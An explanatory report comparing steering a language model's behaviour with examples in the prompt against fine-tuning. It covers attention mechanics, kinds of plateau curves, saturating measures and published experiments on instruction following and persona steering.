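# Why steering a language model with examples in the prompt levels off while fine-tuning keeps improving

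## How examples in the prompt and fine-tuning each change a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chat assistant runs such a model repeatedly to write its reply one piece at a time. By supplying examples of the replies they want, developers can change the assistant's tone, the persona it suggests, the values it expresses and how closely it follows instructions. They can put the examples in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it replies, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the examples and so changing the network itself.

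Prompting and fine-tuning can give similar results with a few examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that prompting levels off after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning makes better use of larger sets. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations involve how a model processes a prompt and how training changes its weights.

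Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers bluntly, and has collected 3, 30 or 300 user messages, each paired with a blunt reply. In one pair, a user asks whether a cover letter is any good, and the reply is "No. It repeats your CV. Cut it to five lines." The developer can put these pairs in the prompt, where each one is called a demonstration, or shot. A prompt with dozens to thousands of shots is called a many-shot prompt. The developer can also fine-tune the model on the same pairs.

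### Tokens, attention and the feed-forward network

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how a model replies to a prompt in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the network then turns the last token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. What the layers do to the vectors depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

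Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer layer has two main parts, attention followed by a feed-forward network. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so a token's vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give, the query stands for the current token as it is compared with earlier ones, the key stands for an earlier token in that comparison, and the value is what the earlier token contributes to the result. The layer takes the dot product of the current query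 q with the key k of every token so far, including the current one. It divides each product by the square root of the keys' length d and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight on token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ (weight on token j) × vⱼ

The output is therefore a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines the results. The original transformer had 8 heads in a layer, and Llama 3.1 405B has 128. Each head's weights always add up to one, so with a longer prompt the head divides the same total among more tokens.

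The feed-forward network then expands each token's vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), sets the negative entries to zero and shrinks the vector back to its starting length. It processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position, so a demonstration can affect a reply only through attention.

### What happens to demonstrations in a prompt

Suppose the developer puts 30 blunt example pairs into the prompt, followed by a new user message. The model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass. A mask in the attention computation stops each token from attending to later ones, so information flows only forward, from the first example towards the new message.

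During this pass, the software stores every token's keys and values at each layer in the key-value cache. To produce the next token of the reply, the model computes a query, key and value for only one new token and compares that query with the stored keys. The cache entries for the 30 demonstration pairs don't change after the model first processes them, and the pairs affect the reply only through these stored vectors.

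The induction head, a pattern that researchers found in very small transformers, is the simplest illustration of how attention can turn stored examples into new output. When the current token has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's probability. If "vintage cars" appeared earlier, a second "vintage" makes "cars" more likely. A looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for much of what demonstrations do. As suggestive evidence, Jurafsky and Martin cite the finding that models become much worse at using demonstrations when researchers disable their induction heads. For the blunt assistant, a looser match would mean that the start of the new reply draws on the starts of the 30 earlier replies, making "No" more likely and "Great question" less likely.

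Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, popularised the name in-context learning for the effect of examples in the prompt. They describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, as an outer loop that gives the model its skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within a single forward pass. They deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or only recognises a pattern it met in training. This report uses the term in both cases, for any change in a model's outputs that examples in the prompt cause while the weights stay the same. In-context steering is the use of in-context learning to change how a model behaves.

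Models use demonstrations in different ways. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which copying a nearby demonstration led to one answer and combining information from across the prompt led to another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the combined answer. Further training on synthetic documents that define something and then ask about it moved models towards combining. So a model learns how to process demonstrations during training, before it sees the demonstrations in a developer's prompt. Adding more of them gives the model more material to process but doesn't change its weights.

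The context window, which is the most tokens a model can process at once, also sets a hard limit on the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues could typically fit 10 to 100 demonstrations into it. If a blunt pair takes 60 tokens, 30 pairs (1,800 tokens) would just fit, but 300 pairs (18,000 tokens) would not. Windows then grew quickly. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used as many as 8,192 demonstrations with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model with a window of one million tokens. The 300 blunt pairs would fill less than 2 per cent of that window.

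### What happens to the same examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses each blunt reply as a target. Given the user's message, the model assigns a probability to the first token of the developer's reply, then to the second given the first, and so on. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, the loss for that token is about 3.9. The loss falls to 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Instruction tuning usually counts only the reply's tokens towards the loss.

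The training software computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and at what rate. An optimiser then moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such step normally averages over a batch of examples. After the last batch, the software starts another pass through the data. With batches of ten, five passes take 150 steps for 300 blunt pairs, 15 steps for 30 pairs and 5 steps for 3 pairs. Unless the developer adjusts the number of passes, a larger training set therefore brings more steps as well as more examples, and a curve of behaviour against the number of examples reflects both.

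To save memory, many developers freeze the original weight matrices and train only low-rank adapters. Each adapter is a pair of much smaller matrices whose product is added to a frozen matrix. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that in reinforcement learning even very small adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning.

After training, the developer can discard the examples. The prompt then holds only the new user's message, and the model's bluntness comes from its changed weights.

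### Where the two procedures part

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. They compared the two methods on the same strings of symbols, which they generated from artificial grammars. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt before a test string or as training data for 50 passes. To keep the comparison fair, they repeated the examples in the prompt up to 16 times and judged each method at its best setting.

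The repetition matters because the mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. In a prompt without repeats, the vectors for the fifth blunt reply cannot depend on the sixth, or on the user's final question. A second copy of the fifth reply can attend to the whole set, but it still passes through the same number of layers, 96 in the largest GPT-3. Fine-tuning processes the fifth reply again after the other 299 have changed the weights, and the developer can add as many passes as seem useful. The change in behaviour can therefore accumulate over hundreds of small weight updates, whereas a prompted model makes a single pass over the demonstrations.

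The effect of a prompt is also temporary. The 30 blunt replies don't change the model's stored weights, so each new conversation has to include them again. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training, whereas a long prompt adds computation to every use. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the effect of a prompt can be described as a change of weights. For a given token, a transformer layer with the prompt produces the same output as that layer without the prompt but with a suitably altered feed-forward matrix. However, the hardware never computes or stores this altered matrix. The alteration also generally differs from one token to the next, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every token of every conversation.

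Fine-tuning also involves measuring and correcting the model's error. The gradient from a token depends on how far its probability falls below 1, so a blunt opening with a probability of 0.5 produces a larger gradient than one at 0.99, and training keeps changing the weights as long as a gap remains. If 30 demonstrations in a prompt leave the assistant blunt only half of the time, no outside process compares its replies with the wanted ones and corrects the difference. The network could have learned some form of error correction in pretraining and carry it out inside its layers, as one of the main theories of in-context learning holds, but the correction would have to fit into a fixed number of layers.

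Fine-tuning lowers the loss by whatever means the data allow, so the model can also learn accidental features of the training data. Brown and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of fine-tuning. If all 300 blunt pairs happen to concern cover letters, the model may learn to associate bluntness with cover letters. The experiment with artificial grammars suggests a similar limit. Fine-tuning was generally better than prompting at telling new valid strings from invalid ones in the grammar it had trained on, but the two methods did equally well on other grammars.

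### Behaviour shaping and task accuracy

Grammars of this kind are used to test whether a model has learned a task. The blunt assistant is a different kind of problem, so results from one may not apply to the other.

Task accuracy is how correct a model's answers are. Translation is a typical case. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 997 pairs of English sentences and their translations into Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, in a prompt of about 85,000 tokens. They scored the model's new translations by how much they overlapped with reference translations. Behaviour shaping concerns how the model answers, such as its tone. The reply "No. It repeats your CV" is blunt whether or not the letter repeats the CV, and a courteous reply may be more accurate than a blunt one.

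Instruction following, which Zhao and colleagues studied, is a borderline case. They tested base models, which have only been pretrained and often continue a question instead of answering it, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. The grades reward both correct content and suitable style, and one experiment partly separates the two. With three good demonstrations, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 on the first turn of the conversations. When the researchers replaced the answer in each demonstration with an answer to a different question of the same category, the style was still appropriate but the content was wrong, and the score fell to 6.24. With answers from other categories, which also had the wrong style, it fell to 4.13, well below the 6.52 that the model scored with no demonstrations. Content matters, but style accounts for more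 of the loss. In classification, by contrast, earlier work had found that demonstrations with random labels do little harm.

There is no reference answer for checking whether a reply is blunt. The developer can have people or a second model read replies to new messages and count the share that are blunt. Alternatively, the developer can compute the probabilities that the assistant assigns to a blunt reply and a polite reply to the same message. The share of blunt replies cannot rise past 100%, but the probabilities can keep shifting towards the blunt reply even after every reply the readers see is blunt.

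## Four kinds of curve that get called a plateau

A bluntness curve that levels off at 100% has reached the top of the scale, but one that levels off at 60% needs another explanation. Other curves look flat but are still rising slowly, and some would turn downwards if researchers added more demonstrations. The invented numbers below give the probability of a blunt reply after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for each of these four kinds of curve.

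| Type of curve | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Diminishing returns | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| True plateau | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decline | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In the ceiling case, the curve flattens because prompting has succeeded. The assistant is blunt almost every time after 100 demonstrations, so there is little left to gain. Some experiments are designed to produce this curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with yes/no answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often the model's next answer fit it too. To see the whole curve, they chose personas that they expected models to adopt nearly 100% of the time within 128 demonstrations.

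The row for diminishing returns follows a power law. If n is the number of demonstrations, the distance still to go is

1 − p = 0.8 × n^(−0.097)

Every tenfold increase in n removes a fifth of that distance. The curve never stops rising, but reaching 0.90 would take about two billion demonstrations. A developer can treat it as flat, but someone trying to explain the curve can't, because a model that still improves slightly with each new example is working differently from one that doesn't improve at all.

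A true plateau stops short of the ceiling. Mathematically, it needs one more term, a constant K that extra examples cannot remove:

1 − p = C × n^(−α) + K

With K = 0 the curve keeps rising towards 1, and with K = 0.40 it settles at 0.60. Estimating K is hard without data from far along the curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas: a power law, a bounded version that is nearly flat at first, an S-shaped logistic curve and a formula they derived from Bayes' rule. On small models they trained on synthetic data, all four came within 3 per cent of the measured curves on average. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, the average errors were 5 to 11 per cent. On seven publicly released chat models, most differences between the formulas were not statistically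 significant. A good fit over the measured range is therefore weak evidence about where a curve will end.

The declining curve has the same first three values as the true plateau, so the two would look identical in an experiment that stopped at 100 demonstrations. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context window, and they left out the last tenth of the window when fitting their formulas. That makes sense for studying how models learn from a prompt, but it hides any decline in that stretch. Declines can come much earlier. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, gave models from one to a handful of persona statements in the prompt as principles to follow. More statements usually moved the model further towards the persona, but for some models, especially Phi-3-medium, the effect sometimes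 shrank as the list grew.

### Probability, log-odds and the horizontal axis

Whether a curve looks flat depends partly on its scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.50 and has no upper limit. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4 in log-odds, as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.92. In the ceiling row of the table, the log-odds rise by 2.3 with each tenfold increase in demonstrations, from 0 to 6.9, although the last increase adds less than 0.01 to the probability.

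Those late gains can matter. When the probability of a blunt reply is 0.99, the assistant gives 10 polite replies in every 1,000, and at 0.999 it gives one. If a user's request to be gentle lowers the log-odds of a blunt reply by 4.6, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50, but from 0.999 only to 0.91. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds another 2.3 in log-odds, but few users would notice it. Late gains are also hard to detect from sampled replies. A developer who reads 100 of them expects one polite reply at 0.99 and probably none at 0.999, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.

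Bigelow and colleagues predicted their persona curves closely with a sigmoid formula in which the log-odds keep growing as a power of the number of demonstrations. But they fitted the formula to probabilities, and near the ceiling even a large error in log-odds barely changes the probability, so the close fit is better evidence about the steep middle of the curve than about its flat end.

A true plateau stays flat on any scale. If the probability is 0.60 after both 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, the log-odds are about 0.4 at both points.

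The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead. On a linear axis from 1 to 1,000, the first 100 demonstrations fill only the leftmost tenth. The curve with diminishing returns rises from 0.20 to 0.49 in that tenth and gains only 0.10 over the rest, so most readers would call it flat. On a logarithmic axis, the four columns of the table are equally far apart, and the gains of 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10 look like a fairly steady climb. Readers can then easily forget that each step needs ten times as many examples as the one before.

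A pass mark can create a plateau on either axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a pass/fail test can turn a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size into a sudden jump. The same thing can happen with demonstrations. Suppose readers would rate the assistant's bluntness at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 in the four columns, but the developer counts only replies rated 5 or more. If the replies in each column vary little, the share that passes jumps from 0 to 100% between 10 and 100 demonstrations and stays there, although the replies are still getting blunter.

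### How each measure can saturate

The probability of a yes/no answer is the simplest measure. Researchers ask the model whether it would make a certain statement and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". No judge is involved, and the measure picks up small changes, but it cannot show a rise in a model that already gives the wanted answer. Miehling and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini's answers on openness were almost entirely at one end of the scale before any steering. Their steerability index allows for the starting point in this way:

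index = (distance to the limit before steering − distance after steering) / distance between the two limits

The index uses distances between probability distributions, but single numbers show the idea. A model that moves from 0.3 to the maximum of 1.0 scores 0.7, while one that moves from 0.9 to 1.0 scores only 0.1. A curve of this index can therefore be low and flat even though the behaviour has reached its maximum.

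A judge model's score from 1 to 10 can reach its ceiling well before the behaviour stops changing. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judge models to rate pairs of replies, scoring the preferred and rejected reply separately. The preferred replies often scored above 8, but some judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Qwen2.5 70B gave both replies the same score in about 44 per cent of pairs. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a study of automatic summaries, all five models averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding made-up content on three public benchmarks, so the score could not rank them.

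How soon scores bunch together depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges on solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the 1–10 scale, while the largest Qwen3 model put most of its scores near 10. Girrbach and colleagues recommend averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4 then returns 8.4 instead of 8, so small improvements show up again.

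Noise can also make a rising curve look flat. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgements to work out how small a difference between two systems a judged benchmark can detect. With Q test questions, J judges and R repeats, the variance of the error is

A/Q + B/J + C/(QJ) + D/(QJR)

A, B and C describe how much the systems' relative scores shift between questions, between judges, and between particular pairings of question and judge. D is the random variation between repeats. More questions shrink every term except B/J, so a longer test doesn't remove the error from relying on a single judge. On questions from MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zhao and colleagues saw instruction following level off, the smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale with one judge and 30 questions. Anand used a common rubric for that figure, which separated systems less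 well than MT-Bench's own scoring instructions. The figure therefore doesn't apply directly to published MT-Bench scores, but it suggests caution about small changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, added three demonstrations to a written instruction and had a judge score the results from 0 to 4. When the target was a specific wording that conveys a sentiment, such as the word "hooray", Gemma-2-9B's average fell from 2.57 to 2.37, which is too small a drop to count as a decline without further evidence.

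A win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one reply to another, saturates when the opponent is weak. If the judge has to pick the blunter reply, assistants with 30 and with 300 demonstrations might both beat the unprompted assistant every time. Comparing the two directly would show whether the extra 270 demonstrations helped, with a 50% win rate meaning no difference. Anand found that such paired comparisons largely remove the problem of the single judge but introduce a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. Researchers therefore need to run every comparison in both orders.

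Researchers can also measure transfer by testing the model on prompts unlike the examples. They could test the blunt assistant on medical questions instead of cover letters, or in open conversation instead of on yes/no questions. The transfer score can stay at the bottom of its scale while the score on familiar prompts climbs, because the model has learned something that applies only to prompts like the examples. Activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's internal activations, provides evidence that the format matters. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) reports a vector that made a model accept correction in multiple-choice questions but not in free text.

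The mismatch can go either way. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering towards refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on free text, while steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised sycophancy only in free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that steering towards sycophancy raised it in free text and steering against it lowered it. Steering against refusal lowered its average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Demonstrations may have different effects from added vectors, but a plateau in yes/no answers could likewise be absent from ordinary conversation.

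### What a fair comparison with fine-tuning requires

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning needs the same starting model for both. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that earlier studies often compared a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, with a fine-tuned model that had 350 million. In those comparisons, prompting seemed to work better on unfamiliar test data. When they used the same models for both methods, with 16 examples each, fine-tuning did as well or better.

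The two methods also have to be compared on the same set of examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. With fairly small sets, prompting generally beat fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Results from the larger training sets show what a developer can achieve in total, but not which method gains more from each example.

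Results can depend on which examples are drawn, so researchers need several random draws. Mosbach and colleagues drew ten sets of each size and tried most of them in three prompt formats. On one dataset, their largest prompted model handled unfamiliar test data well with only four of the ten sets, so a study with one draw could have concluded either that the model handles such data well or that it doesn't.

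Training settings also need tuning. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best number of passes through the data varied widely, with a median of 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models. They note that some studies in which prompting did better had fine-tuned for one to five passes. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested three learning rates and 1 to 15 passes, and fine-tuning often beat prompting with as few as 10 to 100 examples. Any extra examples used to choose these settings should count towards fine-tuning's total.

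The score has to mean the same thing for both methods. Ghosh and colleagues argue that raw loss does not, because the two methods differ in both the weights and the prompt. In their experiments, the loss also fell on strings that broke a rule of the grammar, so a lower loss did not show that a model had learned the rules. Instead, they tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke a rule. For the blunt assistant, a similar measure is the log-odds of a blunt reply against a polite reply of about the same length. This measure barely changes if training merely makes all short replies more likely.

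The comparison also needs a test in a different format from the examples, because the choice of test can reverse which method does better. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described that person. They tested it by giving the description and asking for the name. The model was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Prompting also did better overall on their largest datasets, even though they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. A tone of voice may carry over more easily than the facts in these tests, but a bluntness test made up only of cover letters could not show whether fine-tuning had made the model blunt only about cover letters.

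Finally, researchers should measure fine-tuning at every number of examples, because its curve can level off too. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a small fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.3% with 4 examples to 88.4% with 16, but only to 88.6% with 32. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99 out of 1, typically by about 512 examples, which left almost no room for improvement.

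## How behaviour changes with more examples, in the prompt and in fine-tuning

Few experiments on behaviour meet all of these conditions, but the 2024 comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes close. They used the same examples with the same base models, both in the prompt and for fine-tuning, and repeated the test for each number of examples with several random selections.

### Instruction following in two base models

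The researchers tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B with examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote by combining random pairs of skills, such as digital proficiency and designing training programmes. The answers are long, so Mistral's context window of 32,000 tokens holds only about 50 examples, while Llama's window of 128,000 holds more than 200. The researchers put 3 to 50 examples in the prompt for Mistral and 3 to 250 for Llama, and fine-tuned both models on 3 to 4,000. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and reported the first and second turns separately.

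On the first turn, both prompted models improved as demonstrations rose from 3 to 10 to 20. Beyond 30 neither gained clearly, and Llama's score drifted slightly down after 100. Mistral did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to 50 examples, and its fine-tuned score then kept rising up to 4,000. Llama did better with prompting from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match its best prompt, which held 20 or 30. If bluntness follows the same pattern, a developer with 300 blunt replies and Llama-3.1-8B would get better results by putting 30 of them in the prompt than by training on all 300.

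The judge's scale left room for much more improvement than the extra demonstrations produced. With URIAL, an earlier prompt containing three hand-picked demonstrations and a list of rules, Llama had a first-turn score of 6.95, while Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 8.27. The corresponding scores for Mistral were 6.99 and 8.06.

The same pattern appears on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, with scores across the whole range of example counts. The score is the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on 805 instructions, adjusted for response length.

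| Random SkillMix demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

The first demonstration brings about three quarters of Mistral's total gain and nearly half of Llama's. After ten demonstrations, Llama's score changes by little more than the variation between random draws, and Mistral's falls before partly recovering. A win rate of 15 per cent is far below the maximum. But 50 demonstrations are too few to distinguish a true plateau from a curve that still rises very slowly.

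The training settings changed with the number of examples, which makes the fine-tuning curve harder to interpret. For sets of up to 300 examples, the researchers trained for 6 passes with a batch size of 8. For sets of 1,000 or more, they used 15 passes and a batch size of 128. If those batch sizes are totals, the model received about 225 weight updates at 300 examples, 117 at 1,000 and 469 at 4,000. Any jump between 300 and 1,000 examples could therefore come from the new settings as well as from the data. The improvement from 1,000 to 4,000 is easier to interpret because only the amount of data and the number of updates changed. Six passes may also have been too few for the small sets. In the grammar experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, Llama-3 models typically needed many more, so Llama's weak results from fine-tuning on 3 to 30 examples may partly reflect too little training.

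The two methods differ most on the second turn of a conversation. With more single-turn demonstrations in the prompt, the models handled follow-up questions worse, eventually scoring below the base models with no demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the same single-turn pairs raised the second-turn score, which for Mistral almost matched that of the official chat version. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted models copied the style of the demonstrations too closely.

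Two-turn examples remove part of that problem. Adding a follow-up question and answer to each of the three URIAL demonstrations raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. A prompt with the original URIAL examples plus three two-turn SkillMix examples, under a separate heading, raised it to 6.71, but with six SkillMix examples the score was 6.33. Mistral scored 6.31 with three SkillMix examples and 5.78 with six. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to handle follow-ups, but the benefit stops growing after a handful of examples, and the scores stay below the 7.73 and 7.21 that the official chat versions achieved.

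### What the later demonstrations contribute

At least for short prompts, tests with mismatched answers count against the idea that the plateau occurs because models ignore most of a long prompt. Zhao and colleagues also swapped answers within and between categories in a set of six demonstrations, three from URIAL and three from SkillMix. In both this set and the three URIAL demonstrations alone, they tried moving each answer to the next question. In four of the six combinations of model and mismatch, six bad demonstrations lowered the score more than three did. Llama fell from 5.69 to 2.13 when the answers were shifted by one place, and Mistral fell from 4.13 to 1.50 when they came from other categories. The lowest possible score is 1. Bad later demonstrations can therefore lower the score a lot, even where good ones add little.

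In the same experiment, Mistral scored 6.94 and Llama 6.83 when given only the three answers, almost the same as with complete pairs. With only the questions, both models did worse than with no demonstrations. Three answers are apparently enough to convey the style. With six examples, the questions started to matter. Complete pairs scored 7.43 on Mistral and 7.81 on Llama, while the answers alone scored 7.02 and 6.98. Three replies without their questions might already convey the blunt assistant's tone, but the model would also need the questions to learn when to be blunt.

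The extra three examples in that set came from a greedy search. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix pairs as a fourth demonstration in the URIAL prompt and kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score. They then searched for a fifth and a sixth in the same way, with fewer candidates. The fourth example alone raised Llama from 6.95 to 7.61 and Mistral from 7.00 to 7.52, which matched the best result from any number of random demonstrations. The fifth and sixth raised Llama's score only to 7.81 and did not improve Mistral's. Careful selection raises scores, but they level off just as early as with random demonstrations.

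Some of that gain is specific to MT-Bench, since the search used its scores. On AlpacaEval, the fourth example raised Llama from 7.3 to 8.6 but lowered Mistral from 8.2 to 7.5. Three random SkillMix pairs scored higher than any of these prompts, at 11.6 for Llama and 12.5 for Mistral. The best examples also differed from model to model. On MT-Bench, a set chosen for Mistral helped the larger Mixtral-8x22B a little (8.28 to 8.58) and barely changed the score of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B (5.19 to 5.10).

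Zhao and colleagues also gave the base Mistral model and three altered versions the same 25 SkillMix answers and compared the probabilities each version assigned to every next token. The URIAL prompt changed the probabilities greatly for the first few tokens but hardly at all after that. One likely reason is that the opening of an answer already shows the base model what style to continue in. Fine-tuning on only three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more. But with three examples, the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Mistral scored about the same on MT-Bench, so a larger change in probabilities does not necessarily mean better answers.

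These results are for base models. Most developers start from a chat model, which already follows instructions, and there the demonstrations lowered scores. Mistral's official chat version scored 7.92 on the first turn without a prompt and 7.58 with URIAL. On the second turn, its score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. Adding SkillMix demonstrations lowered its scores slightly further. Demonstrations could still make a chat model blunt, because chat training does not already aim for bluntness. But how behaviour changes with more examples depends heavily on what the model does without any.

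### Personas and wording in the prompt

Miehling and colleagues built the steerability index, which allows for that starting point, using a collection of persona statements from the AI company Anthropic. Each statement is labelled with the trait it concerns, whether it counts for or against that trait, and the confidence in that label, from 0.5 to 1. For example, "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations" counts against agreeableness. The researchers put some statements in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to steer the model. They then asked it yes/no questions about other statements on the same trait.

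Each answer updates a beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities that the model will show the trait. It has two parameters, and an answer raises one of them if it fits the trait and the other if it doesn't, by

increment = 2 × (c − 0.5)

where c is the label's confidence. An answer about a clearly labelled statement counts for nearly 1, and an answer about a doubtful one counts for almost nothing. The researchers build one distribution without steering and one with it. They also build two limits, one for a model whose every answer fits the trait and one for a model whose every answer goes against it. For the distances in the index, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by how far it has to move, that turns one distribution into another.

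Miehling and colleagues tested two models each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 persona dimensions. A single statement moved Llama-3-8B by 0.22 on average towards a trait and by 0.56 away from it. IBM's Granite-7B moved by 0.05 towards a trait and 0.16 away. As the list of statements grew, the curves of the more advanced models generally flattened sooner and at a higher level. They think these models work out what the user wants from the first few statements, which makes the rest redundant. On this view, an early plateau can be a sign of a capable model. Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar difference when they used yes/no answers as examples. Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few, while smaller models often needed more.

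However, these prompts listed principles instead of example replies. "I like pushing people around" states a trait directly, whereas a model has to infer bluntness from a blunt reply about a cover letter. One principle may convey as much as several example replies, so where these curves flatten is weak evidence of where a curve for example replies would.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, added worked replies to their written instructions as demonstrations. They set targets at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the reply need only express autonomy at the first level, must do so through self-directed choice at the second, and must contain the word "self-authored" at the third. The judge scored each reply for expressing the target, following the user's instruction and fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores into one on the same 0–4 scale.

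Averaged over all targets, three demonstrations raised the combined score from 3.10 to 3.12 on Gemma-2-9B, from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the improvement had already come from the written instruction. In a further test with up to 16 demonstrations on a selection of targets, scores for the two broader levels rose mostly with the first few demonstrations and then levelled off. For word-level targets, more demonstrations usually helped less and sometimes hurt. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra examples introduce accidental features of wording, which the model then copies. There were exceptions, such as when Llama had to use particular expressions like "(i.e.,", where three demonstrations raised its score for expressing the target from 1.89 to 2.86.

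### Few matched curves for newer models

Xu and colleagues published in 2026 but tested models from 2024, and they did not fine-tune those models on the demonstrations. A search found no newer study that gave a 2025 or 2026 model the same behavioural examples in the prompt and in training and varied the number of examples. Among the closest studies, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, but its prompts were role instructions beginning "You are" and contained no examples.

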